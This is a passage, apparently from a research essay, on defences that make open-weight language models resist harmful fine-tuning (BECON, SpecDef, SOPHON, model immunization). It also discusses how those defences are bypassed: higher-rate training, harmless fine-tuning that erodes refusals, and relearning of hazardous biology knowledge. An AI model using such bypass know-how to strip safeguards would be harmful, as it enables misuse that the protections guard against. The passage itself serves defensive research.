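The results at other learning rates suggest that the model drifts across a plateau, although the quiet period followed by a collapse in the BECON column looks like metastability. If the model drifts, five passes at five times the learning rate should match 25 passes at the original rate. The result was 34.3%, which falls between the 27.5% at 20 passes and the 50.2% at 50 in the table. Five passes at ten times the rate gave 47.9%, close to the result after 50 passes at the original rate. If noise had to carry the model over a substantial barrier, the higher rates should have shortened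 the wait by much more than five or ten times. The runs used a variant of Adam, so this is only a rough test.

### What a barrier costs ordinary users

People download open-weight models largely because they can adapt them. A barrier against every change in the weights would prevent this, and it would block ordinary users for longer than attackers, because ordinary users have no reason to train at extreme temperatures. A barrier of 69T would last 10,000 steps against an attacker who trains at ten times the normal temperature, and about 10³¹ steps against a user who trains at the normal temperature.

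Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef has this problem fully, because it blocks training on any data. BECON is more selective. After fine-tuning on harmless tasks, the protected model scored 93.5% on judging the sentiment of film reviews (compared with 93.9% for the unprotected model), 88.5% on sorting news (compared with 84.1%) and 16.0% on maths (compared with 18.2%). Before any fine-tuning, it had also lost 4.6 percentage points on a test of school science questions. SOPHON preserves performance on the original task, but keeping the model trainable on new harmless tasks is not one of its two stated goals.

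### A barrier for harmful data only

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows when such selectivity is possible for curvature in a linear model. The developer releases a fixed set of features, and users train a new final layer on them. The developer wants a high condition number on harmful data and a low one on everything else.

Suppose there are two features. In the harmful data, the first has four times the variance of the second, and in the harmless data the reverse is true, so both datasets have a condition number of 4. If the developer doubles the first feature, its variance quadruples, which raises the condition number to 16 for the harmful data and lowers it to 1 for the harmless data. Training on the harmful data then becomes slower, and training on the harmless data becomes faster.

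If the first feature varies most in both kinds of data, the same change slows both kinds of training. Zheng and colleagues show that when the main directions of the two datasets match exactly, in the same order of importance, no choice of features can raise one condition number as far as possible while lowering the other. When the directions differ, their method works in the linear case, and they report that it also works in deeper image classifiers.

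The result is about curvature, but a selective energy barrier would face a similar problem. Harmful and harmless requests both require a language model to follow instructions and write fluent answers, so they probably share many of their main directions. Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, which also suggests an overlap. Narrow knowledge may be easier to separate. Nguyen and colleagues added BECON to an unlearning method and then tested whether the model could relearn what had been removed. After three passes of relearning, it scored 26% on hazardous biology questions, about the level of guessing, while the model without BECON recovered to 51%. They warn that the protection may weaken if the attacker's data differ from the data used to build it.

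Even a barrier that raises the loss only on harmful data can be bypassed, because training on harmless data can still move the weights freely and carry them past it. Harmless fine-tuning undid much of the protection of both RepNoise and TAR. To prevent this, a developer would have to block some harmless fine-tuning too.
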